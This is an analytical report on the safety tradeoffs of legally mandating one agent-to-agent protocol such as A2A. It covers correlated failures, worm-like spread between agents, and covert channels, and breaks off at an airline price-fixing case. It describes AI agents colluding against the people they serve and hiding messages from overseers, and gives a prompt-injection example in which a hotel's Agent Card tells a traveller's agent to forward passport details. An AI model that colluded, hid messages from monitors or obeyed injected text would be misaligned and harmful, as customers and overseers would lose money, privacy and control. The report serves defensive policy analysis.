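# Safety tradeoffs of mandating one standard protocol for agent-to-agent communication

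## How AI agents message each other, and what a mandate would require

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools and sometimes other agents. Someone planning a trip might give an agent a budget and dates and have it compare hotels and make the bookings. Companies increasingly let their agents hand such work to agents that other companies run. To do this, the two sides need a protocol, which is an agreed set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. An agent-to-agent protocol is a published protocol that also covers how agents find one another, authenticate (prove who they are) and delegate tasks.

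No single protocol has become the standard. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine actively maintained protocols and describes a field of overlapping designs that do not work with one another. One contender is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and whose founding backers include Amazon, Microsoft and SAP.

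A government could end the competition between protocols by requiring one by law. The safety argument for a mandate is that agents would misunderstand each other less often when coordinating, and inspectors would need to learn to read only one kind of record. The argument against it is that a single flaw would affect everyone, attackers could concentrate on one target, and agents working against the people they serve would share a channel. The alternative is several competing protocols joined by gateways, which are programs that translate between protocols or inspect the traffic passing through them. A mandate improves safety only if agents would be safer under it than under this alternative.

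A protocol begins as a document called the specification. Software that follows the specification is an implementation, often a library (a package of ready-made code) that many products reuse. A mistake in the specification affects every product that follows it faithfully, while a mistake in one library affects only the products that contain it.

### One booking from start to finish

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the rules of A2A version 1.0. In every exchange, a client makes a request and a server, also called the remote agent, does the work. For example, a traveller's agent (the client) might contact a hotel's agent (the remote agent) for the first time.

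The traveller's agent first fetches the hotel agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that states the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the hotel's own web domain. A client can also find cards through a catalogue of agents, although A2A has no standard interface for such catalogues (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The card lists one or more network addresses in order of preference and describes each skill on offer, in this case room booking, often with sample requests. The hotel can choose to add a cryptographic signature so that clients can check that nobody has altered the card.

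An agent's description of its own skills on its card can help determine whether it gets work. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Schifter (2026) describes building an assistant from about twenty specialist agents at the cloud data company Eon. When an outside agent joins, her team's software turns the skills on its card into a tool description for the model that routes questions.

Next the traveller's agent logs in. A2A allows five kinds of credential check: API keys, ordinary web authentication, the widely used login systems OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate. The traveller's agent has to obtain its credentials outside the protocol, perhaps through an earlier sign-up with the hotel. It must send them with every request, and the hotel's agent must check them each time. The hotel then decides what the traveller's agent may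 do, since A2A prescribes no common system of permissions.

The traveller's agent then sends its request as a message, which carries an identifier, a role that marks which side sent it, and one or more parts. Each part holds text, the contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Under A2A, the agent could write a single sentence asking for two nights in Lisbon from 14 March at under €180 a night, or send the dates and the price limit as separate labelled values.

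The hotel's agent can answer immediately with a message, but for a booking it would more likely open a task, the protocol's unit of work, and return the task's identifier. The task goes from submitted to working and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Two other states pause it. "Input required" means the hotel's agent needs an answer, such as the type of bed, and the client replies quoting the same task identifier. (The A2A specification has a similar example, in which an agent receives "Book me a flight" and asks where from and where to.) "Authorisation required" means the hotel's agent needs a permission or credential, for instance before charging a card.

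If the traveller's agent is working for a travel agency's agent, it may have no authority to approve the payment. It can then pause its own task in the same way and pass the request for authorisation to the agency's agent. A delegation chain forms when one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. The working group advises sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because credentials sent along the chain could be exposed to each agent they pass through.

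While the hotel's agent works, the client can check the task's state from time to time, hold a connection open for live updates, or leave an address for notifications. When the booking goes through, the hotel's agent returns an artifact, A2A's word for the output of a task. This might include a PDF confirmation and a record with the reservation number. The task is then complete and accepts no further messages.

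If the traveller decides to stay a third night, the client opens a new task and attaches the old context identifier, a label that groups tasks and messages into one conversation. The hotel's agent may use it to retrieve the earlier exchange, but it sets its own policy on how long to keep that history.

### Fixed fields and free text

Some of this exchange follows a form that any program can check. The rest is whatever the sender chose to write.

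| Part of the exchange | Fixed by the protocol | Left to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Addresses, protocol versions, supported features, types of login | The agent's description of itself and its skills, sample requests |
| Message | Message identifier, sender's role, links to a task or context | The request or reply, in text, files or structured data |
| Task | Task identifier, current state | The note that explains the state |
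| Artifact | Artifact identifier | The result, with its name and description |

A program can confirm that a message is well formed, that it belongs to an open task and that the sender has logged in. Whether the message asks for something reasonable depends on what the text means, and A2A has no fields for that. Older designs tried to standardize more. KQML, a language for software agents from the early 1990s, had named operations such as "ask" and "tell", so a receiver could at least distinguish a question from a statement by its label. Sander and colleagues found that all the agent-to-agent protocols in their sample carry mixed kinds of content, so mandating one of A2A's rivals would probably leave regulators with much the same division between what a program can check and what depends on meaning.

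Free text also allows prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. A dishonest hotel could use its Agent Card, or the notes on a confirmation, to tell the traveller's agent to forward the guest's passport details to another address, and every field would still be valid. The A2A specification requires implementers to sanitise content against injection attacks, but it gives no method for distinguishing a hostile instruction from an ordinary request.

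### What the client never sees

The traveller's agent can't see how the hotel's agent reached its answer. The hotel's agent may have searched a database, consulted a third company's agent or made something up. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque by design. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* explains that the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is sensible for companies that compete, because a hotel that had to expose its pricing rules to every customer's agent would have good reason not to take part.

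A common protocol can do only a limited amount for oversight. An investigator looking into a bad booking wants an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. If every agent used A2A, the messages would at least share a format, but the working group only recommends that agents provide audit trails for sensitive operations. The remote agent also chooses which messages to keep in a task's history, and clients may not rely on it to keep any particular message unless the two sides have separately agreed to this.

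At Schifter's company, Eon, definitions of terms such as "active customer" vary by team and region, so the remote agent needed the user's identity. A2A had no dedicated place for it. Her team put it in the context identifier, which worked because Eon controlled both ends. The specification discourages clients from making up context identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them.

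The other gap was in showing where an answer came from. An agent might reply that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times in a week without giving the data's source or age or defining "succeeded", and the receiving agent would repeat the number as fact. Eon wrote its own extension to send the query, sources and caveats along with the text. She writes that she would choose A2A again, mainly because it lets customers plug in agents her team has never seen. This is the experience of only one company, and one that favors the protocol, but even its engineers had to add the two things an auditor would ask for first.

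### The difference from MCP

A2A is easy to confuse with the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to other agents. The hotel's agent might use MCP to look up free rooms and A2A to discuss them with the traveller's agent. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer and A2A as the horizontal one.

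Schifter suggests a more practical test: ask who decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows from a database and leaves the caller to interpret them, whereas an agent behind A2A interprets the question itself, chooses which tables to consult, and returns its conclusion.

The boundary between A2A and MCP is blurring, though. Tracking long-running jobs used to be a clear reason to choose A2A, but MCP now has an optional extension for this, described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension*. The July 2026 version of MCP also dropped protocol-level sessions, so each request carries everything a server needs to process it, according to the foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. Rijo reports that the reference buying and selling agents from IAB Tech Lab, an online advertising industry body, mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational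 queries. Sander and colleagues expect short-term pressure towards protocols that do both jobs.

A law that covered only "agent-to-agent communication" would have to distinguish agents from tools. This is difficult because a hotel could offer the same booking service as an agent behind A2A or as a tool behind MCP. Companies could also redesign their services to fall into whichever category suited them.

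### Who runs A2A

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025. That June, it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable release, followed on 12 March 2026. A month later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, though declaring support for a protocol is much easier than running it.

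On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and already oversaw MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by any single vendor. According to Rijo, by November A2A's stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, in the last round of testing before release.

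### Four things agents could have in common

People who argue about "one standard for everyone" often mean different things by it. Agents can share a message format, an identity system, an implementation or an underlying AI model, and these can vary independently.

A mandate for A2A would directly standardize the message format, though some variety would remain. A2A messages can travel in three technical forms (JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON), which must all offer the same functions, and developers may add extensions or define other forms. Everyone would use the same list of task states and the same rules for context identifiers, and would share any flaws in them. Researchers have already found some of these flaws by formal analysis.

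The identity system issues credentials and confirms agents' identities. A2A uses existing web login methods for this and lets each operator choose which. A government could go further and require a central register of agents, or a single authority to sign all Agent Cards. Investigators could then identify an agent much faster, but anyone who broke into the signing authority could impersonate any agent in the country. A law could mandate a message format without mandating an identity system, or the reverse, and each choice has its own risks.

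Developers tend to share implementations even when no one requires it. The project maintains six official libraries, for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C# and Rust. Few teams will write their own if a library gets two agents exchanging messages in an afternoon, as Schifter says it does. According to Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026), the company's framework for building agents in .NET uses the A2A v1 library, so a bug in that library could pass into the products developers build with the framework. According to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*, the developers of the Java library checked that it conforms to the specification and tested it against libraries in other languages. Such tests can catch a library that departs from the specification, but they will pass one that faithfully reproduces a mistake in it.

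The last candidate is the language model that reads the messages and writes the replies. No agent-to-agent protocol determines which model that is. One malicious sentence could therefore work on two hotels that use rival protocols but the same model, and it might work on only one of two hotels that share a protocol but run different models.

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. Agents could form a monoculture in any of these four respects. A mandate on message format creates a monoculture in the format and makes one in the libraries more likely, but it doesn't directly affect the models. So evidence that agents with the same model fail together is not, by itself, evidence against a common protocol.

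### From convergence to compulsion

Companies can voluntarily converge on one protocol without a law. IBM did so when it merged its protocol into A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei also chose A2A, as the standard between its phone assistant Celia and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS platform. App developers who want to work with Celia may feel they have little choice, but the pressure comes from a company, and they can take their apps to another platform.

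Official guidance goes a step further. A government body publishes a recommended standard and relies on its own authority, and perhaps on public purchasing, to get companies to adopt it. China has done this with its own protocol family, the Agent Interconnection Protocols, in the guidance series GB/Z 185-2026. A mandate in the strict sense is a legal or regulatory requirement to use the standard. Technical risks matter more under a mandate. A company that finds a serious flaw in a voluntary standard can switch to another the same week, but under a mandate it would need the regulator's permission or have to wait for the rule to change.

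The A2A standard uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. A law that only required compliance with A2A 1.0 would require encryption in live systems and a credential check on each request. Signed Agent Cards would stay optional, and audit trails would remain a recommendation. A regulator who wanted the mandate to improve auditing would have to turn some of the recommendations into duties, and would then be writing part of the standard.

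Specifying a version in the mandate would be similarly difficult. Version 1.0 changed the message format, and older software cannot read the new one without a compatibility mode. The JavaScript library reached general release on 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. Schifter's team was still using version 0.3 in late August. A law that named version 1.0 would hold everyone to that version until legislators or officials amended the law, even after someone discovered a flaw in the protocol. Naming "the current version" instead would avoid the wait for an amendment, but it would let an industry foundation change legal obligations with each release.

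Connecting competing protocols through gateways also causes problems. If the traveller's agent uses A2A and the hotel's agent uses something else, a gateway has to find an equivalent for each task state and each kind of credential. Anything without an equivalent is either dropped or put into free text. But gateways also give an operator a place to inspect traffic and enforce rules. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts one gateway project, agentgateway, which manages routing, policy and monitoring for agent systems.

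Sander and colleagues think the field will probably settle on a layered set of protocols eventually, because they doubt that any single design can be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt at once. But variety among protocols would protect people much less if nearly all the traffic between them passed through one or two gateway products, since a flaw in one could affect agents on every protocol it connects.

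## Models of shared failure

In the 2000s, when nearly every office computer ran the same operating system, security researchers argued about the risk that one flaw could hit everyone at once. Most of the ideas that people now apply to protocols come from that argument.

### The monoculture debate

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticized Microsoft's dominance. Most of the world's computers ran Windows, so an attacker could use one working worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) almost anywhere. If every kind of machine needed its own attack, attacks would take more work and many targets would no longer be worth the effort. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) makes a similar argument about today's Internet, whose common software suited the conditions it developed in and now has the same weaknesses everywhere.

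Geer and his co-authors proposed, among other remedies, making Microsoft publish the interfaces to its software so that competitors could build parts that worked with it. Their paper, the best-known attack on monoculture, therefore called for more shared interfaces. A shared interface, such as an agent protocol, lets buyers swap one product for another. But the flaw may be in the interface itself, in which case swapping products would not remove it.

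Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later pointed out weaknesses in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that two systems cost more and require more expertise than one, and that a single operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also doubted that two or three vendors provide enough variety to matter, because compared with the hundreds of varieties of South American potatoes, "two is little better than one". Since a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, a second system can also give attackers another way in.

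Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University gave the fuller reply in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that the usual view oversimplifies, and based their own analysis on how attackers react to defences. They had already studied the problem for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on the workshop they held about it in October 2007.

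One model groups attacks by whose mistake they exploit. A configuration attack exploits careless setup by an administrator or user. A technology attack exploits an error by the software's developers. A trust attack exploits a designer's assumption that one machine can rely on another.

A monoculture resists configuration attacks well, because experts can configure one system carefully and everyone can copy it. In a diverse network, someone will misconfigure at least one machine. The workshop's participants believed that bad configuration was the main source of vulnerabilities at the time, though they had no data on this and suspected that only the National Security Agency did.

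Once defenders fix the configurations, attackers turn to software errors, to which a monoculture is vulnerable. Birman and Schneider suggested automated diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges each copy of a program without changing what it does, for example by changing where it stores things in memory. An attack that depends on the exact layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over. This protection isn't guaranteed, and a crash still does harm when people need the system to stay up. They nevertheless concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

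Variety among machines helps the attacker in a trust attack, which exploits the trust that machines within an organisation tend to place in each other. The attacker needs to break into only one machine, and a mixed set has more kinds of flaw to try.

This applies to agents too. A hotel whose agent forgets to check credentials on some requests has a configuration problem, and a mandated, well-tested default setup would help. An agent that believes whatever its partner in a delegation chain tells it has a trust problem, which no choice of protocol will fix. But the defence that made a monoculture acceptable to Birman and Schneider, randomly rearranging each copy of a program, is mostly unavailable here. Rearranging a program doesn't change what it does, so every copy would still follow a bad rule in the specification. Schneider's report acknowledges that standards "are a form of monoculture"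 and that diversity can't stop attacks that exploit the meaning of an interface. The randomising methods of the time also didn't handle interpreted languages, and A2A's official libraries include Python and JavaScript. The workshop still advised adopting standards, but cautiously, and looking for the flaws before attackers do.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can help show the value of having several protocols. It assumes that each protocol has a 5% chance per year of a severe flaw that attackers find and exploit, that flaws in different protocols are independent, and that a flaw affects every agent using that protocol. In the first case, all agents use a single protocol. In the second, the agents are split evenly among four protocols, and each agent uses only one. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the two cases matters.

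On average the two worlds do equally badly, since the expected share of agents hit in a year is 5% in both. With one protocol, a flaw hits everyone one year in twenty. With four, the years look like this:

| Protocols with a severe flaw | Chance | Share of agents hit | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.45% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 17.15% | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1.35% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 75% | 0.5625 |
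| 4 | 0.0006% | 100% | 1 |

With four protocols instead of one, the share of years with a failure rises from 5% to 18.5%, but in nearly all of those years the failure affects only a quarter of the agents. The chance that all the agents fail in the same year falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 160,000.

Variance is the usual measure of this spread. If k protocols of equal size each have a flaw with independent probability p, the variance of the share of agents affected is p(1 − p)/k. For p = 0.05, that is 0.0475 with one protocol and about 0.0119 with four.

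The importance of the spread depends on how harm grows with the share of agents hit. If harm grows with the square of that share, losing every agent is sixteen times as bad as losing a quarter of them. Expected harm is then the variance of the share plus the square of its average, which gives 0.05 for one protocol and about 0.0144 for four. A single protocol's expected harm equals its flaw rate, because either every agent is hit or none is. To match four protocols, concentrated review would therefore have to cut that rate from 5% to about 1.4% a year, removing roughly 70% of the risk.

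On these assumptions, two equal protocols would already reduce expected harm to about 0.026, so Schneier was too pessimistic about the benefit of having two. But equal shares matter. If one protocol has 85% of the agents and three rivals have 5% each, expected harm is about 0.037. A market with a clear leader has therefore lost most of the benefit of variety even before a government mandates a standard.

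*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, a paper on the economics of computer networks, offers a defence of the assumption about squared harm. When many machines fail at once, they wait for the same repair staff, so the network is down for longer. Failing together therefore raises the expected loss, which gives even a firm that cares only about averages a reason to use a mix of software. Spreading money over many shares, by contrast, leaves an investor's expected loss unchanged and appeals only to people who dislike risk.

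Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, modelled a firm that can run one software product or two. They proved that when the two products have comparable attack rates, anyone averse to risk should prefer a mix of both. Shared flaws reduce this benefit. If the products are equally popular and half of the attacks on each also work on the other, a third of all distinct attacks will hit both.

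Using several protocols helps less against leaks than against outages, because the harm from leaks may not grow this way. If a flaw leaks guests' passport details, the damage may be proportional to the number of guests affected, and then one protocol is no worse than four. If a single breach is enough to do all the damage, perhaps because all the agents hold the same secret, four protocols are worse, since at least one is breached in 18.5% of years, compared with 5% for a single protocol.

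### Agents that speak several protocols

The example also assumed that each agent supports only one protocol. A developer who wants customers from all four protocols would rather support them all. If all developers do so, a flaw in any one protocol exposes every agent. The chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5% a year, and expected harm is nearly four times that of a single standard.

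If each agent supports just two protocols and the agents divide evenly among the six possible pairs, one flawed protocol exposes half of them. Expected harm is then about 0.053, slightly worse than with one protocol for everybody. The advertising agents that Rijo describes already support both MCP and A2A. Competition between protocols therefore protects people only to the extent that developers switch off the ones they don't need, and commercial pressure discourages them from doing so.

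Gateways let each agent use only one protocol, but they can bring back a single point of failure. Suppose the four protocols are all connected by one gateway product, and a severe flaw in that product exposes everyone. If the chance of such a flaw is more than about 3.6% a year, four protocols with a gateway do worse than one protocol with no gateway. The gateway would have to be safer than any of the protocols it connects, each of which had a 5% chance of a severe flaw. Several unrelated gateways would spread the risk, but someone would have to pay for them.

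### Where attackers and defenders put their effort

Assuming a 5% flaw rate both with and without a mandate favored the single standard, because attackers concentrate on widely used products. In Chen and colleagues' model, the attack rate on each product depends on its market share. If a mandate doubled the flaw rate from 5% to 10% because more people were looking for flaws, review would have to cut that rate to a seventh for the single standard to break even.

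Defenders gather in the same place, however. Four protocols divide the available reviewers four ways, and the smaller ones may get hardly any attention. 

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) simulated attacks on whole networks and found that diversity did not always improve security, because its effect depended heavily on the quality of the alternative software.

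If a well-reviewed leading protocol has a 2% annual flaw rate and three neglected rivals have 10% each, putting every agent on the leader gives an expected harm of 0.02. Splitting agents equally among the four gives about 0.025 and affects 8% of agents in an average year instead of 2%. A mandate for a good protocol can therefore be safer than a choice among poor ones, provided that somebody reviews the protocol, which the mandate itself doesn't fund.

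### Separate programs, same mistakes

The most doubtful assumption is that failures are independent. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each answer. The method can deliver its promised reliability only if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight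 and Leveson then ran it on a million more and checked its answers against those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and the same Irvine program failed with it every time.

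About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot a way three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may just be hard for everyone, and didn't blame the specification. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and they answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that they had studied only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines.

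Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Changing the language helped less than one might hope. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs drew the wrong circle around three points, and a few failed where the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

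A2A's six official libraries also differ in language and follow one specification, so they probably offer less protection than six fully independent libraries would. They are still better than one. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, average failures fell from 387 per million to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, and the worst single program 10,469 times. The 2014 Heartbleed bug was in an encryption library that much of the web reused, so a single flaw exposed many sites. The blockchain network Ethereum runs on several independently written programs partly to reduce the risk of such shared failures.

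If severe flaws in any two protocols have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the share hit becomes p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. When flaws are independent, ρ = 0 and this is the earlier formula. When protocols always break together, ρ = 1 and four protocols are no better than one. At ρ = 0.3, a flaw in one protocol raises the chance of a flaw in another from 5% to about a third. Expected harm with four protocols is then about 0.025 instead of 0.0144, and review only has to halve a single protocol's flaw rate to match that. Adding more protocols soon stops helping much, because the variance can't fall below ρp(1 − p).

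Failures in rival agent protocols may be correlated, since the protocols can rely on the same web login systems and encryption. The correlation, ρ, is hard to estimate. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare. Severe protocol flaws pose a milder version of this problem. In the example, two given protocols would both have a severe flaw in the same year about once in 400 years if they were independent, and about once in 60 years if ρ were 0.3. No regulator will have records long enough to distinguish these two rates.

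### When an infection spreads

In the models so far, a flaw hits every agent on a protocol at once. Some attacks instead spread from agent to agent, like an epidemic. How far they spread depends largely on R, the average number of other machines that one infected machine infects. In the model in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, an infection reaches a sizeable fraction of the population if R starts above 1, and almost none of it if R starts below 1.

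The more contacts each machine has, the less infectious an attack needs to be to spread widely. For a randomly connected network, *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) puts the threshold rate of spread at one divided by the average number of contacts. In the paper's simulations, the threshold was considerably higher for wireless devices that could reach only their neighbours than for a random network with the same distribution of contacts per device. Agents that can call any other agent on the Internet aren't protected by limited range.

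Immune agents also slow an infection's spread among susceptible ones. Suppose an infected agent contacts 20 others before someone stops it, and each attempt on a susceptible agent succeeds 10% of the time. If every agent is susceptible, R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, is 2 and the infection spreads. If three-quarters of the agents use other protocols and are immune, R is 0.5 and the infection dies out. Protocol diversity then also protects most of the agents that use the flawed protocol, a benefit the variance formula leaves out. With 100 contacts, R is 10 when every agent is susceptible and 2.5 when only a quarter are, so an outbreak occurs in both cases, but in the second it can reach only a quarter of the agents.

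More contact between agents can cancel out other defences. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, points out that a tenfold rise in contacts offsets a tenfold drop in the success rate of each attempt. On a simulated forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in the study passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) experiments, R was 1.66 early on and fell to 0.79 as uninfected agents ran out. A mandate would tend to increase contacts, since its purpose is to let any agent reach any other.

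How much separate protocols help depends on what makes an agent susceptible. A worm that exploits a bug in how A2A software reads messages won't spread to an agent that uses a different protocol. A malicious sentence still might, because it works on the model rather than the protocol. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call shared failures of this kind "monoculture collapse". If the agents on all four protocols in the example ran the same vulnerable model, and the gateways let the sentence through, R would return to 2.

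## Hidden messages and collusion: theory and two market cases

Even without any software flaw, agents can do harm by colluding, which means coordinating against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties. For example, the agents of two rival hotels might agree to keep their quotes high. If all agents used one protocol, its ordinary messages could carry such an agreement. The risk depends on how much agents can hide in the protocol's messages and on what they need to collude besides a way to communicate.

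### The prisoners' problem

Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but he reads every letter and stops any that looks like code. They need a covert channel, a way to pass information without overseers recognising it as a message.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarizes Simmons's earlier answer to this puzzle. The prisoners want proof that the warden hasn't forged a letter, so each letter carries some authentication bits. The sender can use a few of these bits to carry hidden information without changing the visible text. The only drawback is weaker protection against forgery. With 20 authentication bits, a forger's blind guess succeeds about once in a million tries. If five of those bits carry hidden information instead, it succeeds about once in 33,000, a difference the warden would be unlikely to notice. Under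 reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

Authentication is a safety feature, but the optional signature on an A2A Agent Card could add a little room for hidden messages, depending on the algorithm. Schemes that allow only one valid signature per message avoid this problem.

Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, had run into the problem in arms control. The United States was considering a "missile shell game", in which it would hide its missiles by moving them among many sites, and he found that the scheme for verifying them could carry hidden messages. According to a blog post on the history of codes, *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the United States dropped the plan because of its cost, not this flaw. The blogger had asked readers for more than two years how the hidden channel worked,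 without getting an answer.

Later cryptographers generalized the idea. If messages with hidden content have exactly the same probability distribution as innocent ones, no observer can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The more the two distributions differ, the easier detection becomes. In practice, they only need to be similar enough that no feasible computation can tell them apart. On standard cryptographic assumptions, two parties who share a secret key can achieve this with any kind of message that varies unpredictably, provided the sender has a supply of normal messages to imitate.

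The freedom that a format leaves therefore limits what it can hide. If a sender can choose among N messages that would all look equally ordinary, then

hidden bits per message ≤ log₂ N.

If only one message is possible, nothing can be hidden. A status chosen from A2A's eight task states can hide at most three bits, and fewer in practice, because a customer would soon notice if an agent reported a failed booking as completed. Free text can hide far more. If an agent could word a reply in a million equally natural ways, each reply could hide about 20 bits, and twenty replies could hide some 50 letters of plain text. These are upper limits, since the agents would still need a shared key or convention and the skill to use it.

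### What a common protocol changes

A common protocol lets more agents contact each other. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs. If the agents split evenly among four protocols with no gateways, only 124,500 of those pairs, about a quarter, can communicate. Most pairs have no reason to collude, but hotels in the same city do, and a mandate would ensure that their agents could all contact each other. Gateways would have the same effect, so this wider contact counts against a mandate only where the protocols would otherwise stay separate.

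Colluders also need to know whom they are dealing with. A signed Agent Card at a fixed web address lets an agent recognise a partner that kept its word before, and it helps an investigator recognise the same agent over time. A shared vocabulary probably matters less. Two agents that mean the same thing by every field have less to settle before they can exchange signals, but language models already share English, which can express much more than a list of task states.

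The main benefit of a standard for overseers is that it can replace free fields with closed lists, which makes N smaller. It also gives them a baseline for normal traffic. After seeing millions of bookings in one format, an inspector can pick out an agent whose optional fields vary for no apparent reason. With four formats, the inspector needs four baselines and has less data for each. But colluders can study the same traffic, and a universal standard would give them plenty of normal messages to imitate. A baseline should catch careless agents and those that try to send a lot at once, but it may miss patient ones.

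Overseers can also alter messages in transit to disrupt hidden meanings. During the Second World War, US postal censors deleted the X's on love letters and moved the hands of watches sent by post, in case they carried hidden messages. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" A gateway could similarly reword agents' messages, and a single format would make such a gateway easier to build. But the gateway would have to interpret each message well enough to preserve its meaning, and a small change to the wording of a refund condition could cost a traveller money.

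Mandating A2A in its current form would provide the full reach of a common standard but restrict messages very little, because A2A specifies their format without limiting their content.

### What collusion needs besides a channel

Firms that agree on a high price each have a reason to break the agreement, because the first to undercut the others wins their customers. Collusion lasts only if the firms can agree on terms, detect cheating, and punish it.

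Suppose two hotels agree to keep their prices high, but one secretly undercuts the other. The cheating hotel gains €800 a day until the other notices and starts a price war, which costs the cheater €500 a day for 30 days, or €15,000. Cheating therefore pays only if it goes unnoticed for at least about 19 days. If the hotels' agents check each other's prices every hour, cheating almost never pays, so both hotels keep their prices high.

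Baker (1996), an economist who worked on the government's side of the airline case below, made this argument about online commerce in general. A price cut attracts few buyers if rivals match it at once, so sellers may not bother. A newcomer faces the same problem. Baker already pictured buyers and sellers using "intelligent agents" to search for each other.

He also discussed cheap talk, which is communication that is free for the speaker and binds nobody. It can't be used to punish cheating, but it helps a great deal when the main obstacle is agreeing on terms, as it is for firms that sell thousands of products at different prices.

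Firms can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages, when one raises its price and the others follow. As Baker explained, US antitrust law does not treat this as an agreement, even if prices end up above the competitive level. To stop it, a court would have to set the firms' prices itself. The law forbids the process of negotiating and exchanging assurances. So even a protocol with no covert channel would leave agents free to watch each other's prices and follow.

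### Airline fares

In December 1992, after a three-year investigation, the US Department of Justice sued eight of the country's largest airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a data service that the airlines owned (*Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines*, 1992). Nearly every domestic airline filed its fares with ATP in a common format, and ATP sent them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The case is therefore close to a test of what competitors do with a shared protocol.

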